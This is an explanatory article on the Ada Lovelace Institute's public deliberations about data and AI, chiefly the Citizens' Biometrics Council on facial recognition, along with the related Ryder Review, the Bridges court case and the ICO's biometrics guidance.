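# The Ada Lovelace Institute's citizens' juries and councils on data and AI

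## The Institute and its first public deliberations, 2018 to 2021

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research body that studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society. It also brings together groups of ordinary people to study a use of data or AI, question experts about it and then judge it. The best known of these groups is the Citizens' Biometrics Council, whose 50 members spent much of 2020 on facial recognition and related technologies. Other groups considered patient records, contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports.

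The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Institute in early 2018. It committed £5 million over five years, as it reported in *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*, and took on eight partners, including the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. The Foundation wanted the Institute to bring together people with different views on the ethics of data, algorithms and AI, to research how these affect society and particular groups within it, and to promote practices that deserve public trust. The Institute describes itself on its page *Our funders* as independent of government, universities and the private sector, though public bodies have paid for some of its deliberations.

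The Ada Lovelace Institute traces its work to the founding principle that decisions about AI are not legitimate if they leave out the views and experiences of the people the technology affects most. One argument for this principle is that experts can estimate how well a contact-tracing app works, but whether the benefit justifies the intrusion is a political choice, and the companies and agencies that build such systems have far more say in it than the people who live with the results. The other argument is practical, since such an app needs mass adoption and people are slow to install what they distrust. A clever publicity campaign might win that trust without any consultation, but the public would still have had no say in the decision. The Institute presents participation as a complement to legal and rights-based protection, not a replacement for it.

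### Juries, councils and assemblies

Deliberation here means structured discussion in which people study evidence, question experts and weigh options before giving a view. Organisers choose the participants, a small group called a mini-public, to reflect the variety of a population. They usually use purposive recruitment, selecting people to meet set criteria such as age, ethnicity and region instead of drawing a random sample.

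The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit, developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s. A jury typically has 20 to 30 members. According to researchers writing for Policy@Manchester (2020), the University of Manchester's policy blog, it normally lasts three to five days and ends with the jurors answering a clearly framed question by consensus or by vote. A citizens' assembly typically has about 100 members who meet over months, so it can cover a much wider subject before making recommendations. "Council" has no settled meaning. The Institute used the word for its biometrics group, which met in workshops between February and October 2020, according to the Institute's *Biometrics* page. The group had 50 members, more than a typical jury but fewer than a typical assembly, and also produced recommendations.

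All of these differ from a survey in what they can establish. A survey of a few thousand people, weighted to match the population, can estimate how common an opinion is and how it varies between groups. But respondents answer without preparation, some having never thought about the subject, and they react to statements that someone else wrote. Twenty-five jurors cannot show what share of the country agrees with them, but they can show what people come to think after hearing the evidence, which considerations influenced them, and what conditions they would attach to their approval.

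The Institute does not report how many jurors held each view. In *The rule of trust* (2022), on its pandemic juries, it argues that percentages misrepresent deliberation. It writes "some jurors felt" for a view that came up without dominating, and "jurors felt" for one that drew strong consensus or that many people raised. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "jurors felt" means 15 of 25 jurors or 24. Researchers who ran three separate juries on pandemic data sharing did give numbers. They reported in the University of Manchester's *More transparency key to public support for health data sharing* that each jury sat for 36 hours over eight days, and that between 87% and 100% of jurors were at least broadly supportive of the three schemes before them. Those figures cannot be generalised to the whole country, but they do show how united the jurors were.

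### The 2019 survey on facial recognition

The Institute's first work on biometrics was a survey about facial recognition. The polling company YouGov questioned 4,109 people aged 16 and over across the UK, online, between 12 and 16 July 2019, and the Institute published the results that September in *Beyond face value* (2019). Respondents read a short definition of the technology, which warned that it sometimes misidentifies people, and then gave their views on its use by police, schools, supermarkets, employers, airports and public transport.

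On policing, 55% agreed that the government should limit police use of facial recognition to specific circumstances, with CCTV footage from crime scenes given as an example. Yet 71% of the same respondents agreed that the police should be able to use it in public spaces, provided it helps reduce crime, so at least 26% agreed with both statements. A ban on police use was opposed by 65%. Most people, then, would accept police use under certain conditions, and the conditions they endorsed depended partly on which ones the question named.

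People quoting the survey can easily leave out these conditions. Assuming appropriate safeguards, 70% of respondents would permit police to use facial recognition in criminal investigations, but only 49% would permit it in day-to-day policing. One chart in the Institute's report gives 63% for criminal investigations, without explaining the difference. A later report on the UK government's website, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, cites the 70% as evidence of high public support but omits the assumption about safeguards.

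People were warier of facial recognition outside policing, with 67% uncomfortable with its use in schools, 77% with shops using it to track customers and 76% with employers using it in recruitment. For the two commercial uses, the main reason people gave was that they did not trust companies to behave ethically.

YouGov weighted the sample by gender, age, region and social grade, but not by ethnicity, and only 236 respondents were from black, Asian and minority ethnic groups. Of these, 61% were comfortable with the policing scenario, compared with 67% of all respondents. The margin of error for a group this small is about six points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. The difference on consent is less likely to be due to chance, with 56% of minority respondents wanting to be able to consent or opt out, compared with 46% of all respondents.

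The survey also found that nine in ten people had heard of facial recognition being used in the UK, but only 53% claimed to know anything about it, and 5% to know a lot. Among those comfortable with police use, 24% gave as a reason that the technology does not discriminate, for instance by race or gender, although researchers had already found it less accurate for women and people of colour. The Institute concluded that most people were not in a position to hold an informed opinion, and that public deliberation would allow a richer discussion. This is a good argument for a mini-public, but it also raises doubts about the survey, since the Institute was relying on the same respondents' answers to show that the public wanted limits.

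The Institute and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had already called for a pause in sales of the technology, and in September the Institute used those answers to repeat its call. Companies would voluntarily stop selling facial recognition while the government consulted the public and wrote legislation limiting its use to specific circumstances. In the survey, 70% of respondents agreed that companies should pause sales to schools, and 50% agreed that they should pause sales to the police.

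### Patient records and the pandemic

That same month, the first juries the Institute was involved in met in Taunton, Leeds and London. They considered what makes a fair partnership between the NHS and the researchers, charities and companies that want access to NHS patient data. The Institute was a supporting partner. Understanding Patient Data, an initiative then based at the Wellcome Trust, led the work and commissioned it with NHS England, and the research agency Hopkins Van Mil carried it out. Three round tables with patients shaped the questions beforehand, and a survey of 2,095 people followed in January 2020 so that the organisers could compare the jurors' conclusions with the wider public's views.

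The Institute announced the results in *New research evidences accountability, transparency and public participation* (2020), without stating how many jurors had taken part. People would support outside access if it improved care for patients across the country, but not as a way for the NHS to make quick money. They feared that companies would exploit the health service in negotiations. In the survey, 82% expected the NHS to publish details of its data partnerships, 74% wanted the public involved in decisions, and 63% had not known that the NHS gave third parties access. The Institute and Understanding Patient Data asked the government for a national strategy, with a single body to advise NHS organisations, audit their partnerships and find a lasting way to bring public views into decisions.

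Sarah Wilkinson, chief executive of NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national data systems, called the report excellent and acknowledged that patients wanted to contribute to such decisions. Fourteen months later NHS Digital announced General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR), a plan to gather the records of GP patients in England into one central system. Doctors, patients and campaigners objected that people had heard too little about it and had too little chance to refuse, which was the problem the 2020 findings had identified. The plan stalled within weeks.

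By then the pandemic had moved deliberation online. In May and June 2020 the Institute and the research company Traverse, with the participation charity Involve and the software firm Bang the Table, ran the "Lockdown Debate", partly to find out whether online deliberation would work. Over three weeks, 28 people met specialists in live video sessions, and between sessions they read material and posted comments on a website. They had to say in what circumstances technologies such as a contact-tracing app would be appropriate. When they began, the government was testing its first app on the Isle of Wight. Midway through, news emerged that the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings had broken lockdown rules.

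At first, according to the Institute's *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020), the participants struggled to hold any view amid so much uncertainty. They came to think that the app could not be judged alone: its worth depended on whether people could get tests, and whether those it told to isolate could afford to stay at home. They settled on four conditions:

- The government should publish evidence that the technology works.
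- Independent reviewers should assess it.
- Users should know who holds which data, for what purpose and for how long.
- The system should protect vulnerable groups, including people without smartphones and people with reason to fear surveillance.

Most did not want the app to be compulsory, but many felt that residents had a strong responsibility to use it if it came.

A year later the Institute returned to the subject with two juries of 25, as part of a wider project. The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law led the project, and the publicly funded Arts and Humanities Research Council paid for it. The jurors reflected the UK by age, gender, ethnicity and region, with extra places for people clinically vulnerable to COVID-19. Each jury met on Zoom for two and a half hours a day over four days in July 2021, a total of ten hours and less than a third of the time the Manchester jurors had. They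 were to decide what good governance of data-driven technologies consists of, and which uses are proportionate in a pandemic. Both juries heard speakers for and against vaccine passports. The first then studied QCovid, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk from the virus, and the second studied the stalled GPDPR plan.

Some jurors saw vaccine passports as a way back to normal life, while others would not accept them under any conditions. The jurors were more comfortable with risk scoring, as long as clinicians could overrule the score and auditors checked it for errors. They saw large benefits for medical research in GPDPR but distrusted the government too much to welcome them. "I'm furious about the acronym being so close to GDPR," one juror said, suspecting that people would mistake the scheme for the familiar data protection law and ignore it.

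The Institute drew seven principles from the discussions: transparency, accountability, equity, personal freedom, proportionate and time-limited use, emergency planning, and trustworthiness. Some of these were heavily influenced by the briefing. On the first day, Claudia Pagliari of the University of Edinburgh had introduced a "wheel of good governance" that included transparency, accountability, equity and the rule of law, and the question put to the jurors already mentioned proportionality. The jurors' insistence on time limits and their preoccupation with whether institutions deserved trust are better evidence of their own views.

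### Where the conclusions agree and differ

None of these groups rejected the technology outright, and each set similar conditions: openness about who uses the data and why, oversight by someone other than the data user, and benefits for everyone. All of them were suspicious of commercial motives, as were respondents to the facial recognition survey. The Lockdown Debate participants wanted an ethics committee free of political control. The Institute turned this into a recommendation for a Group of Advisors on Technology in Emergencies, which it had already proposed. The 2021 jurors had not heard of that proposal but asked for a similar body, with members of the public sitting beside the experts.

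But the groups worried about different things. In the patient data work, participants mainly feared a bad deal with industry and wanted fair terms for a lasting arrangement. Both pandemic groups feared that emergency measures would outlast the emergency, and wanted them to expire. The two pandemic groups also differed over who was responsible for managing the pandemic. Many in 2020 stressed the citizen's duty to take part, while the jurors of 2021 objected that apps shifted the burden from the government onto individuals, and several asked why they should follow rules that ministers and officials broke. Because the groups had different members and met at different times, the contrast doesn't show that national opinion changed.

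The Institute titled its July 2020 summary of public views on these technologies *No green lights, no red lines* because people's answers were too conditional to yield either. The 2021 juries did draw red lines: technology should not create a two-tier society, exceptional measures should end with the pandemic, and nobody should use technology to surveil, influence, profile or predict the behaviour of individuals. The last of these is hard to apply, because several jurors had seen it as a benefit that vaccine passports might persuade more people to get vaccinated, which is a form of influence. The Institute explained that jurors were uncomfortable with influence for an illegitimate purpose, which leaves regulators to decide which purposes are legitimate.

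## The Citizens' Biometrics Council, 2020 to 2021

The Institute announced the Council in 2019, together with its survey on facial recognition and its call for a pause. Carly Kind, then the Institute's director, promised in a statement published in Identity Week's *UK group calls for halt to face recognition projects* that the Council would bring citizens and experts together and give the public an active role in shaping the use of biometrics. Kind called it a citizens' assembly, but the plan was for only 60 members. According to the Institute's *How to make a Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), a jury might have been too small for so broad a subject, an assembly might have lost focus, and a council was the most the Institute had the resources to run.

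### Finding the members

The Institute hired Hopkins Van Mil, the agency that had run the patient data juries, to recruit the members, design the workshops and lead the discussions. The Institute chose the speakers and the reading, analysed the transcripts and wrote the report. Hopkins Van Mil worked with a market research agency, which invited people who met certain criteria. *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) lists nine of them: gender, age, ethnicity, disability, life stage, employment, socio-economic background, urban or rural home, and attitude to the use of data. Half the members were to come from the Bristol area and half from around Manchester, because the Institute wanted to avoid a bias towards London and make the workshops easy to reach.

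Most organisers of mini-publics instead invite people to volunteer and then hold a lottery among those who do, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on public consent to the use of data, explains. According to its *Social research & deliberation*, Hopkins Van Mil itself used a lottery for its 2024 jury on assisted dying, with the Sortition Foundation drawing 30 people to reflect the English population.

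A lottery gives the organiser less room to pick convenient people, but a simple random draw of 60 would include, on average, fewer than two people from a group that makes up 3% of the population, and about one draw in six would include none. The Ada Lovelace Institute gave disabled people, LGBTQ+ people and people from ethnic minorities more places than their share of the population, according to its *Listening to the public* (2023). It wanted to hear more from these groups because earlier research had found that they were at particular risk from biometrics and too seldom heard in debates about it. An organiser could also do this by lottery, with reserved places, so this reason justifies the quotas better than the lack of a draw.

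Members received a fee for each workshop, at what Peppin calls "industry best-practice rates". The Institute did not publish the sum. (The £130 in its later report was for the 2022 reconvening.)

The Institute also set up three smaller groups, called Community Voices: one for people from ethnic minorities, one for LGBTQI+ people and one for disabled people. The organisers found each group's seven to twelve members through charities and community groups. The groups met for about two hours before the main workshops to suggest what the Council should discuss, and again afterwards to review its findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council.

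The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making visible the invisible* (2020) describes these groups' discussions. The Bristol group talked mostly about the police. One participant, the parent of a young Black son, said that families with that experience reject anything new the police introduce. In Manchester, a participant pointed out that voice assistants do not always work for people with speech impairments. In Brighton, a participant said of airport scanners: "My body will tell you I'm trans whether I want to or not." Better technology would help with the problem raised in Manchester but not the one in Brighton, because a scanner that works correctly still reveals that the participant is trans.

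### The workshops

Each half of the Council was to meet for three weekends between February and April 2020, from ten to four each day. Most members had thought about biometrics only occasionally, according to Peppin's *What is or isn’t OK when it comes to biometrics?* (2020), an account of the first weekend. They brought a picture or newspaper cutting on the subject. Institute staff explained what biometrics are, and someone from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, explained the law. In Bristol, police specialists also described their work on voice and facial recognition. Members then discussed real cases, such as supermarkets that estimate customers' ages, and invented ones, such as a gym that admits people by their faces and an airport that analyses how passengers walk.

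The members also rejected the Institute's question, which covered an informed public's expectations, conditions for trust and red lines. They said it was too complicated and contained at least two questions. One of their suggestions replaced it: what is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometrics?

Fourteen experts spoke in total. Two were ICO officials, and two were the former commissioners for biometrics and for surveillance cameras. Three worked for Yoti and Digital Barriers, companies that develop biometric technology, one for the Metropolitan Police, and one for the office of the West Midlands police and crime commissioner. One came from Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance. The other four were two university researchers, a consultant and a member of the Institute's staff. An oversight group advised on the topics and whether the evidence was balanced. Its members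 came from the ICO, the Metropolitan Police, Yoti, two universities and The Engine Room, a non-profit.

When lockdown began in March 2020, the Bristol members had finished two weekends and the Manchester members one. The Institute initially hoped to resume in person but moved the remaining workshops to Zoom. Manchester held its second round in September, and both groups held their last in October. Sessions lasted up to two hours, with reading and homework on an online forum. Some members needed help with the software. Others dropped out, and the organisers recruited a few replacements, who had missed at least the first weekend. The Institute counts as the Council the 50 people who attended most of the workshops and helped to write the recommendations.

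The Institute concluded that deliberating online is "neither worse nor better" than meeting in person. Members could no longer sketch ideas on paper together, but some found the sessions easier to fit around their lives, and speakers could join for a short session without travelling. Because of the pandemic, members were discussing immunity passports and contact tracing by the autumn, and several thought the emergency justified intrusions they would otherwise have resisted.

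The Institute gives the length of the process as 60 hours, which is the total for both groups. A member who attended everything spent roughly 30 hours in workshops, about three times the length of each of the 2021 pandemic juries.

### What the members recommended

In the final round, members worked in small groups, and each group wrote its own statements. The organisers did not ask the whole Council to agree on them, and Peppin warns readers not to take them as a consensus. The Institute did not publish how many members supported each statement. It sorted the statements under six headings, with advice from some of the members and the oversight group. The published list has 31 statements, although the Institute later counted 30, and a few sentences appear under two headings.

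- Independent oversight, legislation and regulation: members asked for a Biometrics Act, reviewed every year, with prison among the penalties. They wanted an independent regulator with "teeth", like the Financial Conduct Authority, which would license uses of biometrics after examining what data a company wanted, why, and how it would store them. Every company would have a "Biometrics Officer" who answered for its conduct. Until the laws were in place, nobody should roll the technology out on a large scale.
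- Data management: a gym or bank should destroy a customer's biometric data when the customer leaves. Companies should not pass such data to one another, and they should improve their security before biometrics spread further, because nobody can replace a stolen retinal scan.
- Proportionality across different contexts: using biometrics for social control is not OK, while national security can justify their use if someone defines it properly. On crime prevention the members recorded "mixed views". Cameras on a crowd outside a railway station seemed acceptable to them, but body-worn cameras did not, because of their effect on Black people and other ethnic minorities.
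- Bias, discrimination and accuracy: developers should remove all racial bias from a system before an ethics committee even looks at it. They should also use more representative data and hire a wider range of people.
- Consent and opt-out: private companies should need customers to opt in. The public sector calls for "a different approach", with red lines. Another statement proposed an opt-out instead, possibly with exceptions for health and national security.
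- Transparency: people should be able to find out, in simple language, what data an organisation holds on them and for how long, and should have a way to investigate how it uses them.

In the discussions that led to these demands, members compared the use of people's faces with website cookies, for which companies already have to ask permission. They also saw problems with relying on consent. Criminals would opt out of police cameras, and people are hardly free to choose if refusing means standing in a longer queue. Some members concluded that shops and gyms should ask each person for consent, while broad public approval could be enough for public health and safety measures.

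On policing, one member challenged the assurance that cameras look only for people on a watchlist. "But you could have anything on the list," the member said, imagining someone being listed for having attended the Extinction Rebellion protests. Better cameras would not resolve this concern about who writes the list and who checks it.

### The accuracy targets

The statements on accuracy contradict each other. In one, members asked for 99% accuracy in police uses and at least 95% in others. In another, they wrote that the technology "needs to be 100% accurate". They never defined accuracy, although experts had talked to them about false positives, false negatives and the thresholds at which a system declares a match.

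The definition matters a great deal for live facial recognition, in which a computer compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Suppose 10,000 people who are not on the list and ten who are walk past the camera, and the system recognises all ten. If 99% accuracy means that the system wrongly flags 1% of people who are not on the list, the police receive 100 false alerts and ten correct ones, so one alert in 11 is right. At 95% accuracy, they receive 500 false alerts with the same ten correct ones, and only one in 51 is right.

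But 99% could equally mean that the system recognises 99% of the people on the list, which doesn't measure how many strangers it flags. It could also mean that 99% of all the system's decisions are correct. A camera that never raised an alert would then easily exceed 99%, since it would be wrong about only ten people in 10,010.

An average can also hide the racial bias that the members wanted removed. If 1,000 of the 10,000 passers-by are Black and they receive 40 of the 100 false alerts, the system still meets the 99% target overall, but its error rate is 4% for Black passers-by and below 0.7% for everyone else.

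No facial recognition system can guarantee 100% accuracy, because a match is an estimate of how similar two faces are. Taken literally, the demand for 100% would therefore require prohibiting the technology. Yet Chang (2022), in *Countermeasures*, the Institute's later policy report on biometrics, wrote that the Council "did not call for sweeping bans". The demand and Chang's account can be consistent, because the members who wrote one statement did not commit the others to it.

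Some speakers asked what would happen if the technology became perfectly accurate, and so a more powerful tool for surveillance. Members largely replied that it would need safeguards either way. The percentages probably reflect how worried people were about mistakes. A more practical demand for "a way of challenging false results" also came up in the discussions.

### From 31 statements to three clusters

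The Institute condensed the list into three clusters: more comprehensive legislation and regulation, an independent and authoritative oversight body, and minimum standards for designing and deploying the technology. It showed the clusters to the oversight group, the Community Voices groups and some Council members. The Council did not write them, though they are often mistaken for its work. For example, Biometric Update's *It’s all about trust when the public discusses biometric surveillance* presented them as the headings of the Council's recommendations.

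The Institute also changed the content of the members' 31 statements when it condensed them, so the statements are the more reliable record of what the Council asked for. The Institute dropped the percentages and asked instead for developers to reduce errors as far as possible before deployment. It also dropped prison, leaving sanctions, fines "or other mechanisms". It added ISO 27001, an international standard for information security that none of the statements mentions. Members wanted an independent body, but the Institute warned that a new one might add to the confusion and preferred to strengthen the planned joint Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. That is a reasonable reading, since members had complained that there were too many bodies.

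### Was the design fair?

The Institute had taken a position on facial recognition before the Council met. Kind's slides for the Institute listed its current work on the technology as the Council, an independent legal review under the barrister Matthew Ryder, and "advocating voluntary pause on further deployments". A convenor that already has a position could choose speakers and reading that lead participants to the same conclusion.

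The Ada Lovelace Institute replied that no material is neutral, because a company's expert, a campaign group's leaflet and any summary by the Institute would each reflect a viewpoint. It therefore gave members openly partial sources from several sides, relied on the oversight group to check the range, and let members question everything. Kind had also presented the moratorium as a way to make time for public debate, not as something the debate was supposed to endorse.

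The list of speakers supports the Institute's account. Five of the 14 came from biometrics companies, the police or a police commissioner's office, and only one came from a campaign group. The members' rejection of the original question suggests that they were not easily led, and *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that elites cannot easily manipulate mini-publics by framing the issue.

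The members, though, seem to have heard little disagreement that the law on biometrics was out of date. The ICO and both former commissioners had already argued this in public, and one member found it remarkable that everyone they had heard from, "without fail", had told them the matter needed sorting out. The Council's call for new legislation, which the Institute had already made, is therefore unsurprising. Its verdict on deployment is better evidence of independent judgement, because the members called for a stop to large-scale rollout until there were laws, which is less than the full pause the Institute had proposed.

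The membership of the oversight group, which advised on the evidence, raises the opposite worry. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's project page, *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council*, the group included Lindsey Chiswick, head of intelligence and covert policing at the Metropolitan Police, and Julie Dawson, director of regulatory and policy at Yoti. Both also spoke to the Council as experts, as did Ali Shah of the ICO, a third member of the group. Chiswick, whose force was using live facial recognition, then peer-reviewed the report.

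Peppin disclosed the overlap between the oversight group and the speakers, but defended it only by citing the group's range of expertise. The other peer reviewers included Ed Bridges, who had won a court case against South Wales Police over facial recognition, so the police view faced opposition. The Council also asked for licences and prison sentences, which it would hardly have done if the police and the industry had controlled it. Still, the Institute could easily have kept the two roles separate by finding another police speaker and another vendor.

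The complaint from LGBTQI+ members is harder to dismiss because they took part in the Council. They said the discussions had focused more on racial injustice than on prejudice against gay and transgender people. Peppin suggested two explanations: the Black Lives Matter protests were in the news during much of the deliberation, and some people are uncomfortable talking about LGBT issues. The protests can explain only part of the imbalance, because the Council was about halfway through its work when it stopped in March 2020, two months before that year's protests began. The choice of speakers may be a simpler explanation, since none of the 14 represented an LGBTQI+ organisation. None represented an organisation for ethnic minorities or disabled people either, but the evidence did cover race, through research on how badly facial recognition performs on darker skin. The Institute acknowledged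 the complaint in its report and concluded that no public engagement is complete without marginalised groups.

There is also a more general objection to exercises like this. Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022), in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, examined British mini-publics on data and AI, the Council among them. They were impressed by how well ordinary people handle technical subjects, but warned that the organisers can set the agenda and steer how participants see an issue, and that an exercise with a narrow brief may serve only to legitimise a decision, which they call "participation-washing". They added that mini-publics do not give citizens any power to decide. In an earlier paper, Hintz (2021), in *Towards Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, had judged that very few of these exercises are mere washing. (The authors work at Cardiff University's Data Justice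 Lab, which also supplied one of the Council's speakers.)

The charge of washing does not fit the Council well. Its question was very broad, and although the Institute was campaigning for a pause, it had no power to make policy and so had no decision of its own for the Council to legitimise. The point about power does apply, because the Institute told members from the start that it could not promise action on their recommendations, only that it would try to get the right organisations to pay attention. A public body that commissions a jury can at least commit to responding.

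The Institute hired Ursus Consulting to carry out an outside evaluation, which might have settled some of these questions. Ursus observed the workshops and planning meetings and collected feedback from members and speakers. Peppin wrote in March 2021 that its findings would appear separately, but no published copy can be found. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, has an entry on the Council, but its sections on process, outcomes and lessons are blank. Nearly everything known about how the workshops went therefore comes from the Institute and the company it hired to run them.

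## From recommendations to regulation and law, 2020 to 2026

In August 2020, a month before the Council resumed its work online, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought the case with the campaign group Liberty. He had twice been close enough to police cameras for them to scan his face, while Christmas shopping in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018.

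Human rights law lets the police interfere with someone's privacy only if clear rules govern the interference and it is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The court found the rules too vague, because they left officers to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. The force had also failed to assess the privacy risks properly, or to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But Bridges lost on proportionality, because the court thought the effect on him was small, since the system deleted the image of anyone who did not match the watchlist. Liberty objected that the court should have considered the effect on groups of people as well as on Bridges.

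The court did not ban the technology. It accepted that the police have a common-law power to use it, and it treated a force's own written policies as part of the rules. A force could therefore try to comply by writing stricter policies, without waiting for Parliament. *The Ryder Review* (Ryder, 2022) reports that several witnesses questioned by Matthew Ryder's legal team, including government ministers, wrongly believed the court had declared the South Wales trials lawful. They had assumed that if the police had a power, any use of it was lawful.

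### The Ryder Review

Ryder's work began before the judgment and separately from the Council. In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for an independent review of how biometric data could be used and kept. Six months later the government had not responded, so in January 2020 the Institute commissioned one itself, covering England and Wales. Ryder, a barrister, worked with three colleagues and an advisory board, and writes that the Institute never tried to direct them.

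Between September 2020 and February 2021 the team interviewed 24 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. They included Home Office ministers, the commissioners for biometrics and for surveillance cameras, and staff of the ICO, two police forces, Liberty and Big Brother Watch. Ryder had planned to give public and private uses equal attention, but few companies engaged with the review, so it deals mostly with public bodies.

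None of the witnesses thought the existing law was good enough, but they disagreed about the remedy. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police thought new guidance on live facial recognition would be sufficient. Chris Todd of West Midlands Police complained that officers had to work case by case with laws older than the technology. Liberty and Big Brother Watch wanted any new law to ban live facial recognition outright.

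Ryder made ten recommendations:

1. Parliament should pass a law, not tied to any one technology, setting out what public and private bodies must do before they use biometrics on the public.
2. The law should cover classifying people as well as identifying them.
3. Codes of practice should set detailed duties for particular sectors or technologies.
4. A legally binding code on live facial recognition should follow as soon as possible, for companies as well as the police.
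5. All use of live facial recognition in public should stop until the law and the code are in place.
6. The new rules should add to existing duties on human rights, equality and data protection, not replace them.
7. A national Biometrics Ethics Board should have a statutory role in advising public bodies.
8. The board's advice should be public, and a public body that rejects it should explain why within 14 days and before deployment.
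9. The government should simplify oversight and fund it properly, with either an independent regulator or a specialist commissioner inside the ICO.
10. Researchers should gather more evidence on private uses.

Two lawyers had pointed out to the team that people can sue after an organisation has broken the law, but little stops it from doing so in the first place. Ryder's first recommendation was therefore that organisations should publish assessments of a system's effects on equality and privacy, test its accuracy, and show that its use was necessary and proportionate before trying it on anyone. Public bodies would also have to consult the ethics board. Most of the police witnesses opposed compulsory referral, and Chiswick argued that forces would seek the board's advice anyway. Ryder replied that, if so, a requirement would not burden them. The witnesses also generally opposed giving the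 board a veto, and Ryder did not propose one.

### Categorisation and the suspension

The second recommendation addresses a gap in data protection law. The UK's General Data Protection Regulation gives biometric data its strongest protection only when an organisation processes the data to identify someone. A shop's camera might measure customers' faces to guess their age and sex. The measurements could identify each customer, but the shop can argue that this isn't its purpose and that the weaker, general rules apply. The ICO interprets the law more strictly, but Ryder thought a company could challenge that interpretation.

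Ryder compared this with lawmakers' earlier mistake of assuming that records of who contacted whom, and when, needed far less protection than the messages themselves. In the same way, sorting people by race or emotion can harm them even if nobody learns their names. European data protection authorities wanted to ban categorisation by characteristics such as ethnicity and sex. Ryder asked for safeguards equal to those for identification rather than a ban, because few of the witnesses had thought about the subject.

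On the suspension, Ryder argued that it was still unclear when, if ever, live facial recognition could be lawful. The review also cites DNA retention as a precedent for what can happen when the police start using a technology before the rules are ready. In 2001 Parliament let the police keep DNA samples almost indefinitely, after a sample they had kept unlawfully helped to convict a rapist. Within a few years the UK had the world's largest DNA database, which included children, people who had never been charged and a disproportionate number of young Black men. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK in 2008, but Parliament did not change the law until 2012.

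The comparison with DNA is imperfect because the DNA database grew with every sample the police kept, while a live facial recognition system deletes the faces it does not match. A later law could therefore end most of the intrusion at once.

Chiswick's position implies another objection to a suspension. If better guidance could fix the defects, forces could keep using the cameras while they wrote it. The court's treatment of police policies gives this some support. A suspension would also have deprived the police of a tool for finding suspects. Parliament had still not passed the law by December 2026, so a suspension that began when Ryder reported would have lasted more than four years. Its supporters could answer that ministers would have legislated faster if the police had been waiting for the cameras. Liberty and Big Brother Watch thought Ryder's position did not go far enough, because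 a suspension implies that safeguards can eventually make the technology acceptable. They considered the technology's harms to human rights "unmitigable".

### What Ryder took from the Council

The Council had only a slight influence on Ryder's review. Ryder mentions it in the chapter on evidence, after noting the ICO's view that citizens' councils could help to inform policy. Ryder writes that the review "benefited" from the Institute's work and that the Council produced "thoughtful recommendations", but the chapter does not discuss what the members recommended. The arguments for a new law and for covering categorisation draw on the interviews, court judgments and foreign legislation. Ryder also concludes that public opinion matters but that legislators and regulators must decide how to protect fundamental rights.

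In *Countermeasures*, which the Institute published in the same month as Ryder's review, Chang combined the 2019 survey, the Council's findings and Ryder's legal analysis into one set of proposals. Parliament would pass a law covering identification and categorisation by public bodies and companies. A new independent regulator would set scientific standards for accuracy and validity, publish a register of public-sector uses and take complaints from the public. Sensitive uses would need its approval in advance, which it would give only after weighing the harm to individuals, groups and society.

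This went further than Ryder's ethics board, which could only advise, and was closer to the licensing regulator the Council members wanted. It also reversed the caution of 2021, when the Institute had warned that another body might add to the confusion. Chang's proposed moratorium was also broader than Ryder's suspension because it covered categorisation in public services and public places, on which Ryder had found too little evidence to recommend a ban.

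A group of ordinary people and a team of lawyers both called for new law. They had heard from many of the same sources, including the two former commissioners, the ICO, the Metropolitan Police and Big Brother Watch. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for new law than it would be if each had reached it from separate evidence.

### The ICO consults the Council

The Council had its most direct effect on the ICO, which cannot make laws but publishes guidance on how to comply with data protection law. In 2022 the ICO was preparing guidance on biometrics and had considered which of the Council's recommendations it could use. That November it presented its plans to 30 Council members in three online workshops totalling just over five hours. The Institute had wanted at least 24 members to take part, about the size of a citizens' jury.

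The members felt that the ICO had taken strong steps towards meeting their concerns, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. One member was "positive" about how the ICO had taken up their recommendations but "still somewhat apprehensive" about how organisations would use the data. Many still believed new legislation was necessary. They doubted that the ICO had the powers and staff to prevent every unlawful use, and some asked what it could do about uses that were lawful but unethical, which guidance on existing law cannot properly address.

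Members also remained worried about consent, because biometrics become harder to refuse as they become more common. They feared that badly designed systems would shut out disabled people and people without digital skills, and pointed out that most of the public know little about the ICO. The Institute suggested that the ICO publicise its enforcement action and produce a version of the guidance for ordinary readers.

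The ICO published its draft in August 2023, on the same day as the Institute's report on the workshops. It acknowledged that the discussions had "helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do". No other public authority gave the Council as much credit. But the ICO did not identify any passage it had changed because of the members. The Institute also wrote its report with the ICO's input, so neither document is an independent account of the members' influence.

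The final guidance, published in February 2024, explained the law on biometric recognition. It left out categorisation, including emotion recognition, which the ICO had reserved for a second consultation. It also could not create the Biometrics Act, the licences or the prison sentences that the Council had asked for, because only Parliament can do that.

### The government turns to legislation

For several years the government's plans went in the other direction. Its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have abolished the post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, a change Ryder had feared would weaken oversight. The bill lapsed when the 2024 general election was called. In May 2025 the Institute published another legal analysis, which described the UK's rules as an inadequate patchwork and again called for legislation and an independent regulator. William Webster,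 a professor at the University of Stirling, became Commissioner that November, after the biometrics part of the job had been vacant for almost a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

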